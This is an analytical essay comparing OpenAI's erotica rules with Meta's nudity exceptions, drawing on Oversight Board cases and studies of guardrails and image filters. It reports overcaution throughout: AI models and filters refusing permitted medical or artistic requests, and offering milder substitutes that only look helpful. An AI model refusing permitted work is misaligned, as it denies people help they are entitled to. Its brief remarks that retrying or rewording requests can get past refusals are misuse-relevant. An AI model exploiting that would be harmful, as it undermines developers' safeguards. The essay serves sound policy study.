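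The edit may have made little difference in practice, because "creative" had never covered all fiction. Both versions give the example of a user who asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, and both mark an explicit story as a violation. A novelist who read only the rule could reasonably have expected it to allow such a story, since writing fiction is creative.

OpenAI also changed its example answers to that request. In February it accepted either a flat refusal or a story that stopped short of explicit detail. In October it showed only one acceptable answer, in which the model says it can't write explicit content and then offers the milder story. OpenAI had announced a general move to this style, which it calls "safe completion", in September.

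A generative model can respond to a request for nudity with something milder, which a platform can't do when it labels or hides a photograph. The substitute may be good enough for a romance writer, but a surgeon who wants to show patients what a mastectomy scar looks like can't use a picture of a woman in a shirt. If a model offers that picture, the exchange may look helpful even though the model has failed to provide something the developer's rules allow.

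OpenAI also changed who can lift the restriction. In February the erotica rule had the spec's highest level of authority, then called "Platform". In September OpenAI renamed that level "Root" and placed it above "System", which had been equal to it. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. By October the ban on sexual content involving minors was at Root, while the erotica rule was one level down, at System. Operators and users can't override a System rule either, but its position below Root implies that OpenAI can override one for particular products or groups of users. That would suit the adult mode, which the company has since postponed.

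Users have more control over some other rules. The rule against abuse, for example, is a default that users can override, so the model should insult a user who asks to be mocked. A hospital that builds an app on the model cannot override the erotica rule in this way and has to rely on its purpose falling within a permitted context.

Local law can restrict the model further. If a country's law requires the model to leave out something the spec would allow, OpenAI says the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The user would then know that the law, rather than OpenAI's own rule, blocked it.

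### Younger users and the 2026 rewrite

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that made the rules stricter for them. OpenAI committed to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and told the model to take extra care with sexualised roleplay, graphic or explicit content, and body image. OpenAI's release note is stricter on roleplay and has the model refuse to take part in immersive sexual roleplay with teenagers. An August 2026 update added guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers.

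The general rules still apply to teenagers, including the contexts in which sensitive content is allowed. A 16-year-old who asks how to examine her breasts for lumps has a medical reason, but she can't tell from "extra care" whether she will get a diagram, a written description or advice to see a doctor. OpenAI also promised not to be condescending to teenagers, which favours a direct answer. Seven months earlier, Meta had restricted particular categories of images to adults, which makes it clearer which images a teenager can see.

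OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document was reorganised around values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The release note (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*) says the update "adjusts some behavioral defaults" but lists no change to the rule on sexual content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. A major change to the erotica rule is therefore unlikely, but a release note can omit a small change, as the edit from "creative" to "artistic" shows.

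### Counting the exceptions

If model rules were developing as Facebook's did, successive versions should name more permitted contexts. The table counts the contexts that OpenAI names in the rule itself and in the sentence that introduces it. It leaves out the permission to transform user-supplied material because that concerns the task rather than the subject.

| Version | What OpenAI bars | Contexts named | Count |
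|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 content policy, 2022 | Images that are not "G-rated", including nudity | None | 0 |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Content unsuitable for a professional conversation, such as erotica | None | 0 |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Erotica | Scientific, historical, news, creative, educational, medical | 6 |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Erotica | Scientific, historical, news, artistic, educational, medical | 6 |
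| Model Spec, October 2026 | No change announced | No change announced | – |

The number of exceptions in OpenAI's rules rose from zero to six in a single revision and stayed there. Facebook took about ten years to go from no exceptions to a list that included breastfeeding, mastectomy, art, birth and protest, often adding them one or two at a time. OpenAI's record doesn't show that gradual pattern so far, but the record is short, and the first row covers a single image generator while the others cover OpenAI's models in general.

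OpenAI also groups its exceptions into broader categories than Meta does. Its "medical" exception covers birth, mastectomy, self-examination and gender confirmation surgery, all of which Meta names separately. Its "news" and "historical" exceptions would together cover most pictures of famine and war. Meta's list would be much shorter if it used categories as broad as OpenAI's.

More importantly, the contexts OpenAI names are only examples, because its rule also allows "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate." When Facebook added birth to its list, it allowed pictures that it had previously banned, at least on paper. If OpenAI added "breastfeeding" to its rule, it would only confirm what the rule already allows. The number of named contexts therefore measures how much guidance OpenAI gives, but it is a poor measure of how much nudity OpenAI permits.

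### Lists of exceptions and appeals to context

Meta's rule lists specific exceptions, while OpenAI's relies on context in general and gives some examples. The difference is clearest in borderline cases such as protest. Meta lists protest as an exception, so a campaigner can know before posting that a photograph of a topless march is allowed. OpenAI doesn't mention protest, so someone who wants a poster of the same march has to infer that the picture isn't erotica or that a protest is an appropriate context. Both conclusions seem right, but neither is stated in OpenAI's rule.

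OpenAI's rule has the advantage for uses that Meta's exceptions don't cover. Facebook's staff discussed ice bathing in Finland in 2019 but didn't adopt an exception, so a photograph of naked bathers with visible nipples still breaks Meta's rule, however innocent it is. The same scene does not count as erotica under OpenAI's rule.

OpenAI's exception for art is harder to apply than Meta's. Meta's depends on the medium, which a reviewer can usually see, while OpenAI's depends on whether the context is artistic. An explicit drawing in the style of Courbet might be art, erotica or both, and the spec provides no test for deciding. Its two worked examples for this rule, the story on the train and the factual question about intercourse, both concern text rather than images.

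OpenAI has itself made a good argument for more specific rules. A model has access only to the current conversation, which rarely includes the user's full situation, and OpenAI says specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". It also argues that a clear public rule lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". By that standard the erotica rule works well for the nurse's leaflet, where a refusal is plainly a bug, but badly for the explicit drawing, because the artist can't tell whether a refusal is a mistake or what OpenAI intended.

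More examples would help if they were difficult. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples in the 2026 spec have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. The older question about intercourse has the same problem, since few people would mistake it for a request for pornography. An artist would learn more from a pair of similar nude drawings, one acceptable and one not.

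Judging a request by its context also means relying on what users say about themselves. OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and accepts that the model may give information when a request is worded one way and refuse it when worded another. For example, the model should help a shopkeeper who wants to prevent shoplifting but not someone who wants to get away with it. A thief could ask the shopkeeper's question, but OpenAI treats that as misuse by the person, not a fault in the model. It is stricter about targeted political persuasion, warning that people could get around the policy by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The erotica rule is closer to the shoplifting case, because anyone can claim to be a nurse but a model that demanded proof would turn away real nurses.

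One passage in OpenAI's spec could lead a cautious model to refuse scientific or medical requests that the erotica rule permits. The section on transforming a user's own material says that the policies on restricted and sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, and that the model shouldn't supply new disallowed material even for seemingly legitimate research. OpenAI probably means that material in a permitted context isn't disallowed, which would make the two rules consistent, but readers and models have to infer this.

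Meta's specific exceptions reduce this uncertainty for the people they cover. If Meta removes a woman's mastectomy photograph, she can point to the rule that allows it, and Barrington's supporters could campaign for that rule because they knew it was missing. Users of an AI model have no comparable missing rule to campaign for. They can only complain that a refusal was wrong in their context, which is harder to prove from a single case. But Meta also has to define each exception, such as what counts as breastfeeding or as a protest, and its reviewers then have to apply that definition to pictures that its writers never imagined.

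## Why long lists of exceptions are hard to apply

In early 2023, Meta's public nudity policy named only a few contexts in which a woman's nipple could appear on Instagram, such as breastfeeding and protest. Reviewers worked from a longer list that added at least 18 factors about nipples and these exceptions. Outsiders learned of some of these factors through a dispute over two photographs in which no nipple was visible. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) overturned Meta's removal of both photographs.

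### Two photographs, reviewed until someone removed them

The photographs came from the transgender, non-binary couple whose posts Instagram had taken for sexual solicitation. One of them was about to have top surgery, which creates a flatter chest, and the captions announced a fundraiser to pay for it because insurance cover had been hard to get. In the first picture, from 2021, both are bare-chested with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. In the second, from 2022, one is clothed and the other covers their nipples with their hands.

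Meta's systems first classified the 2021 post as unlikely to break any rule. Three users then reported it for pornography and self-harm, and human reviewers cleared it. After a fourth report, another reviewer removed it.

Meta's automated systems flagged the 2022 post twice, and reviewers cleared it both times. Two users also reported it, but the system closed their reports without showing them to a reviewer. The system then flagged the post a third time, and this time the reviewer removed it. The couple appealed both removals, and human reviewers upheld them.

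Meta restored the posts only after the Board selected the cases, and called the removals "enforcement errors". It couldn't explain why its reviewers had found a violation. It also couldn't identify every policy its automated systems had been enforcing, although it knew that a nudity classifier had twice sent the 2022 post for review.

### How covering a nipple broke a different rule

The public rule on sexual solicitation sets two conditions for an implied offer of sex. The post must offer or ask for sex indirectly, typically by providing a way to get in touch, and it must contain something sexually suggestive, such as a pose. The couple had asked only for donations and visits to a website selling T-shirts.

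Meta's internal "Known Questions" guidance defined both parts more broadly. A link to a social media profile or to a subscription site such as Patreon counted as an offer, and the Board thought the couple's fundraising link would technically count too. The list of suggestive poses included bare "female breasts" covered by hands or objects. But the nudity policy allowed topless pictures as long as something covered the nipples, so the tape that made the 2021 picture acceptable under that policy counted against it under the solicitation policy.

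The Board found that neither picture was suggestive and that the breasts weren't "female", since neither person identifies as a woman. A reviewer could learn how they identify only from the text of the post. Meta admitted that reviewers sometimes removed innocent posts through an "overly-technical application" of the guidance. It gave the example of a model who seems to be posing suggestively and tags the photographer to credit them. Her post meets both internal criteria although nobody is soliciting sex.

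Here Meta's internal guidance was stricter than the public rule, but elsewhere it was more generous. Reviewers were supposed to allow visible nipples in any explicitly non-binary, gender-neutral or female-to-male transgender context. The public policy didn't mention this, although Meta told the Board that the couple's pictures would have been acceptable even with uncovered nipples. Some people who wrote to the Board couldn't tell whether the public exception for gender confirmation surgery covered photographs taken before an operation, or transgender women who had had breast augmentation. Under the internal guidance, it covered photographs taken before surgery in a female-to-male or non-binary context, but covered transgender women who had had breast augmentation only if there was a scar over the nipple.

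A user who reads only the public rule may post something that reviewers will remove, or hold back something that reviewers would allow. OpenAI also leaves some internal policy distinctions out of its published specification, so its users may face the same uncertainty.

### The reviewer's questions about one photograph

A reviewer might receive a photograph of a bare-chested person with a caption about surgery. The table puts the guidance that the Board quoted into an order the reviewer could follow. The Board didn't publish the order in which Meta's reviewers ask the questions, and it left out the detailed criteria for breastfeeding, birth and protest.

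| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is a nipple visible? | Go to step 2 | Go to step 7 |
| 2 | Is the context explicitly female-to-male transgender, non-binary or gender-neutral? | Allow | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Does the person present as female, or is there a male-to-female transgender context? | Treat as female and go to step 4 | Treat as male and allow |
| 4 | Does the picture show breastfeeding, birth or its aftermath, or a protest? | Allow | Go to step 5 |
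| 5 | Is the post about breast cancer awareness, or has the person had a breast removed? | Allow | Go to step 6 |
| 6 | Has a transgender woman had breast augmentation that left a scar over the nipple? | Allow | Remove |
| 7 | Does the post show covered female breasts and link to a profile, payment page or fundraiser? | Remove as sexual solicitation | Allow |

Step 3 contains what Meta called its "default to female" principle. If the context is unclear and the person looks female, the reviewer applies the stricter rule. Combined with step 2, this means Meta would remove a picture posted by a woman who isn't transgender but allow the identical picture from someone who identifies as non-binary. A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart from the photograph alone, because the person's gender identity may be stated only in the caption or not at all.

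The scar criteria are also confusing because "scarring" means different things in different cases. After a mastectomy, it includes the area where the breast tissue used to be, so no actual scar has to be visible. The guidance also permits a nipple that is rebuilt from other tissue, stencilled or tattooed. For a transgender woman after augmentation, there must be scarring over the nipple itself. A reviewer who applies one meaning to the other case can misjudge it.

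The couple's 2021 picture goes straight from step 1 to step 7, where the tape and the fundraising link both count towards removal unless the reviewer considers the caption. Without the tape, it would have gone to step 2, and the caption would have been enough for the reviewer to allow it.

Each exception adds a question that a reviewer could get wrong. If a picture requires six answers and a reviewer gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.98^6, or about 89 per cent. The reviewer would reach the right decision somewhat more often than that, because some wrong answers wouldn't change the outcome. Even so, an exception that helps one group of users makes every other picture that has to be checked against it a little harder to judge.

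### Whether to drop the word "female"

The Board called Meta's standard "unworkable". Removing the distinction between male and female nipples would eliminate steps 2, 3 and 6, but the Board's members disagreed about whether to make that change.

Some members wanted a policy that ignores sex and gender. They pointed out that Meta had committed itself to the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which has provisions on eliminating gender stereotypes. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual intimate imagery under a neutral rule. The remaining members argued that human rights law permits distinctions by sex if they are reasonable, objective and serve a legitimate aim. They thought Meta didn't have to adopt a neutral rule and that doing so might cause other harms.

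The disagreement depends partly on how many non-consensual images the ban on female nipples stops, and the decision doesn't include that figure. The Board cited surveys in which 90 per cent of the victims of such images were women, which explains the concern but doesn't show how well the ban protects them. It asked Meta to find out how much the nudity policy helps and whether its separate policy on sexual exploitation needed strengthening. It also suggested warning screens and age limits as alternatives to removal.

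The Board's main recommendation was compatible with all these views. The Board asked for "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" that don't discriminate by sex or gender identity, following an assessment of their effects on human rights. Meta's current rule still refers to female nipples.

*Misgendered During Moderation* (Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, 2024) analysed 83 public comments on the case, most of them by people who wrote from a transgender perspective or represented a transgender organisation. The commenters overwhelmingly thought the policy excluded transgender people, but they too were divided over how to change it. Some wanted Meta to clarify its wording, while others wanted it to stop treating nudity differently by gender. The commenters chose to write in, and about three-quarters of all the submissions came from the United States and Canada, so they don't represent Instagram's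 users as a whole. But they included many of the people the surgery exception was meant to help.

To explain how its nudity rule applies to each kind of body, Meta would have to publish more criteria, which users would then have to understand. A gender-neutral rule would be shorter, but Meta would have to either allow far more nudity or remove pictures of shirtless men. OpenAI's rule against erotica avoids this choice, but the model may apply different standards to men and women when classifying pictures as sexual.

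### How repeated review adds up

Reviewers had cleared each of the couple's posts more than once before someone removed it. Even a small risk of error in each review can lead to a wrongful removal, because a cleared post can be reported and reviewed again.

Let e be the chance that a reviewer wrongly removes an allowed post. The post survives one review with probability 1 − e, and n reviews with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance that somebody removes it is therefore

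1 − (1 − e)^n

If e is 5 per cent, the chance of removal is 5 per cent after one review, 14 per cent after three, about 26 per cent after six and 40 per cent after ten.

The formula assumes that the reviews are equally error-prone and independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the next reviewer's more likely. In practice, reviewers share the same guidance and see the same picture, so their mistakes will often coincide. If they coincided completely, a post would either be removed at the first review or survive them all, and six reviews would be no riskier than one. The real risk is probably between that of a single review and the formula's result. The couple's reviewers clearly didn't all make the same mistake, so the later reviews did add to the risk.

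The 5 per cent is only an illustration. Meta reported that between April and June 2022 it restored content after 21 per cent of appealed nudity removals on Instagram. That figure covers only appealed removals, so the error rate of a single review may be much higher or lower.

People who want a post removed can increase the number of reviews, n, by reporting it again. The Board warned that users do this to harass marginalised groups, and the founders of the mastectomy support groups had asked Facebook in 2016 to limit repeated reports. Meta could also require two reviewers to agree before it removes a post that others have cleared. If each reviewer errs 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time, and the total risk of a wrongful removal over six such double reviews would be about 1.5 per cent. However, a harmful post cleared by mistake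 would be harder to take down.

Someone whose request is wrongly refused by an AI model can send it again and may get a different answer, because models usually generate answers partly at random. If a model refuses an allowed request 20 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will refuse three times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. Retrying also helps someone who wants a banned image. If such requests succeed 5 per cent of the time, six attempts give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. Random error therefore tends to make platforms remove allowed posts and AI models produce banned images.

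This applies only to the random part of the error. A filter that always blocks a certain word will block the same request every time, so the user has to reword it. Extra layers of safeguards can also add wrongful blocks within a single request, as OpenAI found with its earlier image generator. And a developer can watch for people who keep trying, a defence that doesn't depend on any single refusal.

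### Whether AI reviewers handle nested rules better

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policies, compared with 3,014 in those of Bluesky, a smaller social network (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026). A human reviewer can't reread Meta's policies for every post, but an AI model can, so it might apply a long list of exceptions more reliably. Researchers tested parts of this idea in 2026. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores from those tests may understate what is now possible.

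The most direct test of exceptions comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*. They studied guardrails, programs that check conversations between users and a chatbot for violations. With the help of AI models, they wrote 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including sexual content and privacy, and paired each one with three sets of rules. The guardrail had to read a set and list every rule the chatbot had broken.

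The easiest set averaged 16 rules, each of which applied independently. The next set added exceptions and conditions, which raised the average to 29 rules. An exception could cancel a violation of another rule and sometimes added its own requirement, while a condition could turn an acceptable answer into a violation. The hardest set expressed similar rules in invented terms, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about ordinary safety policies.

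OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right violations in 54.0 per cent of cases with the standalone rules, 35.3 per cent with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9 per cent with the invented terms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.1, 30.4 and 13.7 per cent. The measure is demanding because a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Other AI models set the answer key by majority vote. Human experts agreed with it more than 90 per cent of the time in the samples they checked, but even occasional errors in the key would lower an exact-match score. The drop from the standalone rules to those with exceptions is more informative than either score alone, though the rules with exceptions also gave the models more to read.

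Exceptions became the main source of error for most models in the middle set. A common mistake was applying an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. In a nudity case, that would mean allowing a pornographic picture because its caption mentions breast cancer. Instagram's classifier made the reverse mistake when it missed the mention of breast cancer in the Brazilian post.

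Zhang and colleagues also asked the models about one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already gathered together. In the set with exceptions, GPT-5.5's exact-match score rose from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model built to apply rules that its user supplies, improved from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse this way with standalone rules, so the benefit came from matching exceptions to their rules. Someone still has to do that matching, and checking each rule separately costs more. The test used only text and had no human scores, so it can't show whether a trained reviewer would have done better.

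*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model changes its decision about an image when the rule changes. A museum, a lingerie shop and a family website, for example, might treat the same nude differently. The study paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every image was acceptable under some of its policies and banned under others. A model earned credit on the main score only when it judged the same image correctly under both a policy that allowed it and one that banned it.

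Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100 on these pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Several specialised guardrails scored below 5, which suggests that they detected risky pictures but made little use of the policy they were given. Song and colleagues then trained a small model on matched pairs, in which the image stayed the same and only the policy changed, and it scored 72.1. But on kinds of policy that weren't in its training data, it classified only 69.9 per cent of individual cases correctly, compared with 90 per cent for people.

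The paper concluded that nudity was among the easier subjects for many models, but its detailed results cast doubt on this. On the four nudity policies in the familiar part of the test, the three commercial models were right only 51 to 56 per cent of the time. A small model that blocked almost everything scored 82 per cent, because most of those images broke the policy in force. The commercial models must therefore have let many banned images through. They scored much higher on a separate medical policy, at 88 to 94 per cent. But a model that never correctly blocked anything scored 97 per cent on that policy. A model could do well there by allowing everything, so the high scores are weak evidence that the commercial models understood the medical exception.

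One of the test's own policies also shows how easily an exception can be drafted badly. The description of its general social media policy lists medical and educational content as allowed, but it also bans exposed nipples outside art, culture and sport. The code that determines the correct answer follows the ban, so a model that allowed the Brazilian breast cancer photographs would lose marks even though a line in the description seems to permit them.

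The test did not include captions either. A model given only the image could not have identified the couple on Instagram as non-binary, or used that fact to choose between steps 2 and 3.

Majumdar and colleagues did include the text of each post. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and compared guiding a model with written rules to guiding it with examples of earlier decisions. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model both for finding violations and for avoiding false alarms. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.60 with the full rules and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22. Fewer than 30 of those posts were violations, so the difference between rules and examples is too small to be meaningful, but the lead over Bluesky's system is large enough to take seriously. Gemini cost about three times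 as much to run with examples as with rules.

In this study, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to the human judgements when the researchers added detailed definitions and exceptions to the bare labels. This suggests that detail can prevent over-enforcement if the reviewer can take it in. But the models may have used only part of the detail. When the researchers asked two of them to quote the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. Some of the others may not have applied to these posts, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

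Exceptions also caused some of the disagreements between models. When two models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, one cited the definition of rudeness more often and the other cited the exceptions more often. Two of the researchers then judged which model's decision was better, and they often disagreed too.

Bluesky's rules are a poor stand-in for Meta's nudity policy. Bluesky's nudity label covers artistic nudity as well as other kinds, so the models didn't have to distinguish a painting from a photograph or look for a mastectomy scar. The researchers also didn't test whether the models were biased against particular groups or how they would respond to changes in a platform's policy, leaving both to later work.

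All of these tests measured how well a model judges existing material against written rules. A developer may use a model that way to check images before users see them, but an image generator also has to apply the rules when it creates an image, and none of the studies tested that. Better rule-following wouldn't correct bad guidance either. Under Meta's Known Questions, the woman who tagged the photographer she had modeled for met both criteria for sexual solicitation. A human reviewer might have noticed that she was only giving credit and left the picture up, but an AI reviewer that applied the guidance exactly would have removed it every time.

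## Why automated filters block images that the rules allow

When Instagram's classifier removed the Brazilian breast cancer post in October 2020, it missed the Portuguese words that qualified the picture for an exception. According to the Oversight Board, the user had added no comment, so only the picture itself showed the post's purpose, through its pink background, its title and a short label under each photograph.

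The filter removed this post because it didn't read the words, but no classifier that detects only nudity can apply an exception that depends on an image's purpose. Even a perfect nudity detector would have found the visible nipples and removed the post. Making such a detector more accurate means it removes more exempt images, because it misses fewer of them.

Meta's models also learn from reviewers' decisions, which can teach them that some pictures of nipples are acceptable. But a model can learn to distinguish these pictures only from differences in the material it receives, such as a baby at the breast or a surgical scar. A photograph from a lesson on self-examination may look just like an erotic one, in which case only the surrounding text shows its purpose.

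A filter could first record what a picture shows and then decide separately whether the rules allow it. When Song and colleagues built their test of changing image policies, they had three AI models record facts about each picture, such as which body parts were bare and whether the context was medical. A program then applied each policy to those facts. The three models agreed on 97.5 per cent of the facts, although many of these were probably easy to judge. With this design, a company could add an exception by editing the program, without retraining the models that describe the pictures.

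Other filters do not consider an image's purpose. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image filter, defines one category as all images that show a naked woman's breast, even if it is pixelated. Another category, "Grotesque", includes "ugly scars" and body lesions. If an operator blocked both categories, the filter could reject a photograph of a mastectomy for both the breast and the scar.

Facebook asked the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a program had removed the post. The Board disagreed, arguing that when removal is entirely automatic, users are in effect subject to whatever rule the classifier applies. It also pointed out that because Facebook's rule treats male and female nipples differently, an inaccurate classifier's mistakes mainly affect women. It accepted, though, that a company of Facebook's size needs automation to find banned images.

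Instagram's figures suggest how many such mistakes went uncorrected in 2020. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues reported in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that Instagram had found 93.5 per cent of the nudity it removed in the third quarter before anyone complained. In the first quarter, it restored 108,300 items removed for nudity. In the next two quarters, when the pandemic had made appeals unavailable, it restored 3,300 and 3,200. They inferred that about 100,000 items had probably been removed wrongly. Their estimate assumes that Instagram removed similar numbers of images and made mistakes at a similar rate throughout the year. But the 97 per cent fall in restorations almost certainly happened because users couldn't appeal, not because the filters improved.

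### Three classifiers and 143 censored artworks

Early nudity filters measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured. They were less reliable with unusual lighting and different skin colours, and they flagged pictures of people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies. Developers later replaced them with neural-network classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three of these classifiers distinguished art from pornography.

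Platforms keep their classifiers secret, so the researchers used three public ones: NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They ran each on three collections. The first contained 143 contemporary works that platforms had censored and that artists had then given to the campaign group Don't Delete Art. The second contained 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and the third 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the share of each collection that the classifiers marked as unsafe.

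| Classifier | Censored artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art because it was more lenient towards nudity in general, not because it was better at recognising art. It also missed more than a quarter of the pornography.

The figures for the censored works don't show how often filters block art in general. Platforms had already removed every one of those images, so the collection over-represents pictures that moderation systems get wrong. The study also counted all art as safe, while Meta's exception excludes photographs that are themselves artworks. About two-thirds of the 143 works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so some of the study's false positives would have been correct removals under Meta's rule.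 This may partly explain why platforms removed all 143 works although no classifier flagged even half of them. The study suggests two other explanations, that classifiers had improved since the removals or that platforms use stricter ones.

Two of the three classifiers wrongly flagged female nudes more often than male ones. NudeNet wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of WikiArt's female nudes and 5.5 per cent of its male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 per cent. OpenNSFW2's rates were almost equal, at 35.0 per cent for female nudes and 35.7 per cent for male ones. On a platform with Meta's rule, which bans only female nipples, the classifier may therefore add to women's disadvantage by wrongly flagging images of them more often than images of men.

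The classifiers also flagged some artists' work more often than others'. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt works, including 11 of the 53 by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Serebriakova's nudes are more lifelike, which may explain the difference.

Riccio and colleagues then tried to correct the classifiers by training them further on WikiArt nudes and pornography from Reddit. All three became more than 95 per cent accurate on new images from those two sources. But they passed only about 60 per cent of the censored works as safe, and Private Detector's rate fell from 78.5 to 57.9 per cent. The extra training had apparently trained them to distinguish WikiArt images from Reddit images, which didn't help them classify contemporary photographs.

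The researchers got better results by adding text. They used CLIP, an AI model trained to match pictures with descriptions, to compare each image with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". In the best version, CLIP passed 84.7 per cent of the censored works and 97.9 per cent of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught only 82.8 per cent of the pornography, far less than NudeNet. The phrases came from the researchers rather than the people who had posted the images, so the method did not use captions like those in the Brazilian picture.

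Witt, Suzor and Huggins studied how Instagram moderated images of women's bodies and estimated that up to 22 per cent might be false positives. This figure is an upper limit for Instagram's moderation as a whole, not an error rate for its filters, because an outsider can see that an image is gone but often can't tell whether a classifier, a reviewer or the user removed it.

### A filter that is 98 per cent right

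A company can block many exempt images while its filter appears to work very well. Suppose users post 10,000 nude images, 500 of which are covered by an exception. If the filter performs as NudeNet did in the study, it removes 95.8 per cent of the banned images and 34.7 per cent of the exempt ones.

| | Posted | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned images | 9,500 | 9,101 | 399 |
| Exempt images | 500 | 174 | 326 |
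| Total | 10,000 | 9,275 | 725 |

Of the filter's 9,275 removals, 9,101 are correct, or about 98 per cent, but the filter has removed more than a third of the exempt images. The second figure matters more to a woman who posts a mastectomy photograph, because it shows how often the filter removes pictures like hers. The company divides the errors by all its removals, and exempt images are so rare that even a high error rate among them barely changes the result.

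Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because it favours a filter that ignores the company's exceptions. The current filter classifies 94.3 per cent of the images correctly. A filter that deleted every nude would get 95 per cent right, because it would catch all 9,500 banned images and wrongly delete only the 500 exempt ones.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. The 5 per cent share of exempt images is an assumption, and the 34.7 per cent comes from works selected because platforms had censored them. At NudeNet's WikiArt rate of 8 per cent, the filter would remove only 40 exempt images. If 2,000 of the 10,000 images were exempt and the original rates applied, it would remove 694 of them, and the share of correct removals would drop to about 92 per cent. The error is easier to notice when the exception is more common, so a company is least likely to spot the problem in its totals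 when it affects people who rely on the rarest exceptions.

The example also shows why a company might keep such a filter after noticing the problem. A filter with CLIP's rates would remove 77 exempt images instead of 174, but it would leave up another 1,235 banned ones, or about 13 for each exempt image no longer removed. The company could instead have people check every removal, but they would have to look at about 53 nudes to find one wrongly removed.

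Speed is another reason to use a simple filter. In tests by Song and colleagues, Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, judged an image in about 0.3 seconds but scored only 1.6 out of 100 for changing its decision when the policy changed. Gemini 3 Flash did far better but took about six seconds. That delay would be a problem for a platform that checks every upload, but someone waiting for an AI model to draw a picture might hardly notice it. AI developers can therefore consider context more carefully than platforms can. This advantage may not last, since a small model that Song and colleagues trained for the task beat both and took under 0.2 seconds.

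### Harmless requests that sound sexual

A generator can also refuse a request because of its wording, before there is any picture to check. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of such refusals. For most subjects, the researchers started with harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into requests for pictures. Gemini then filtered out any that had become harmful. When people checked samples of the requests Gemini had labelled harmless, they found that more than 92 per cent were harmless. The researchers then ran each request through another AI model eight times and kept those it often refused.

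This left 4,600 requests on nine subjects, including violence, privacy and sexual content. The researchers also wrote harmful versions to check whether a system that accepted the harmless requests was accepting everything. They tested five systems on a smaller selection. The table gives the refusal rates for sexual content.

| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
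| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Stability AI) | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all nine subjects, systems that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but the trade-off varied between systems. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and Imagen 3 both refused every harmful sexual request, but DALL·E 3 had just over half as many wrongful refusals as Imagen 3.

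The researchers deliberately kept requests that were likely to fail, so these refusal rates don't represent everyday use. They also defined a harmless request as one whose picture would suit a general audience. The test therefore shows how systems respond to sexual-sounding words in requests for ordinary pictures. It doesn't cover requests for nudity that the rules allow, such as a nurse asking for a drawing of a bare breast.

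When Gemini rewrote the harmless sexual requests to sound safer, the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 36.5 to 7.0 per cent, while Imagen 3 still refused about half. Only two-thirds of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning, so someone who avoids a refusal this way may get a picture they didn't ask for.

### Refusal by the model or blocking by a filter

A request may fail because the model itself declines it, usually in words, or because a filter around the model blocks it, often with an error message or a blank image. A developer can adjust a filter without changing the model, but usually has to retrain a model that refuses too much.

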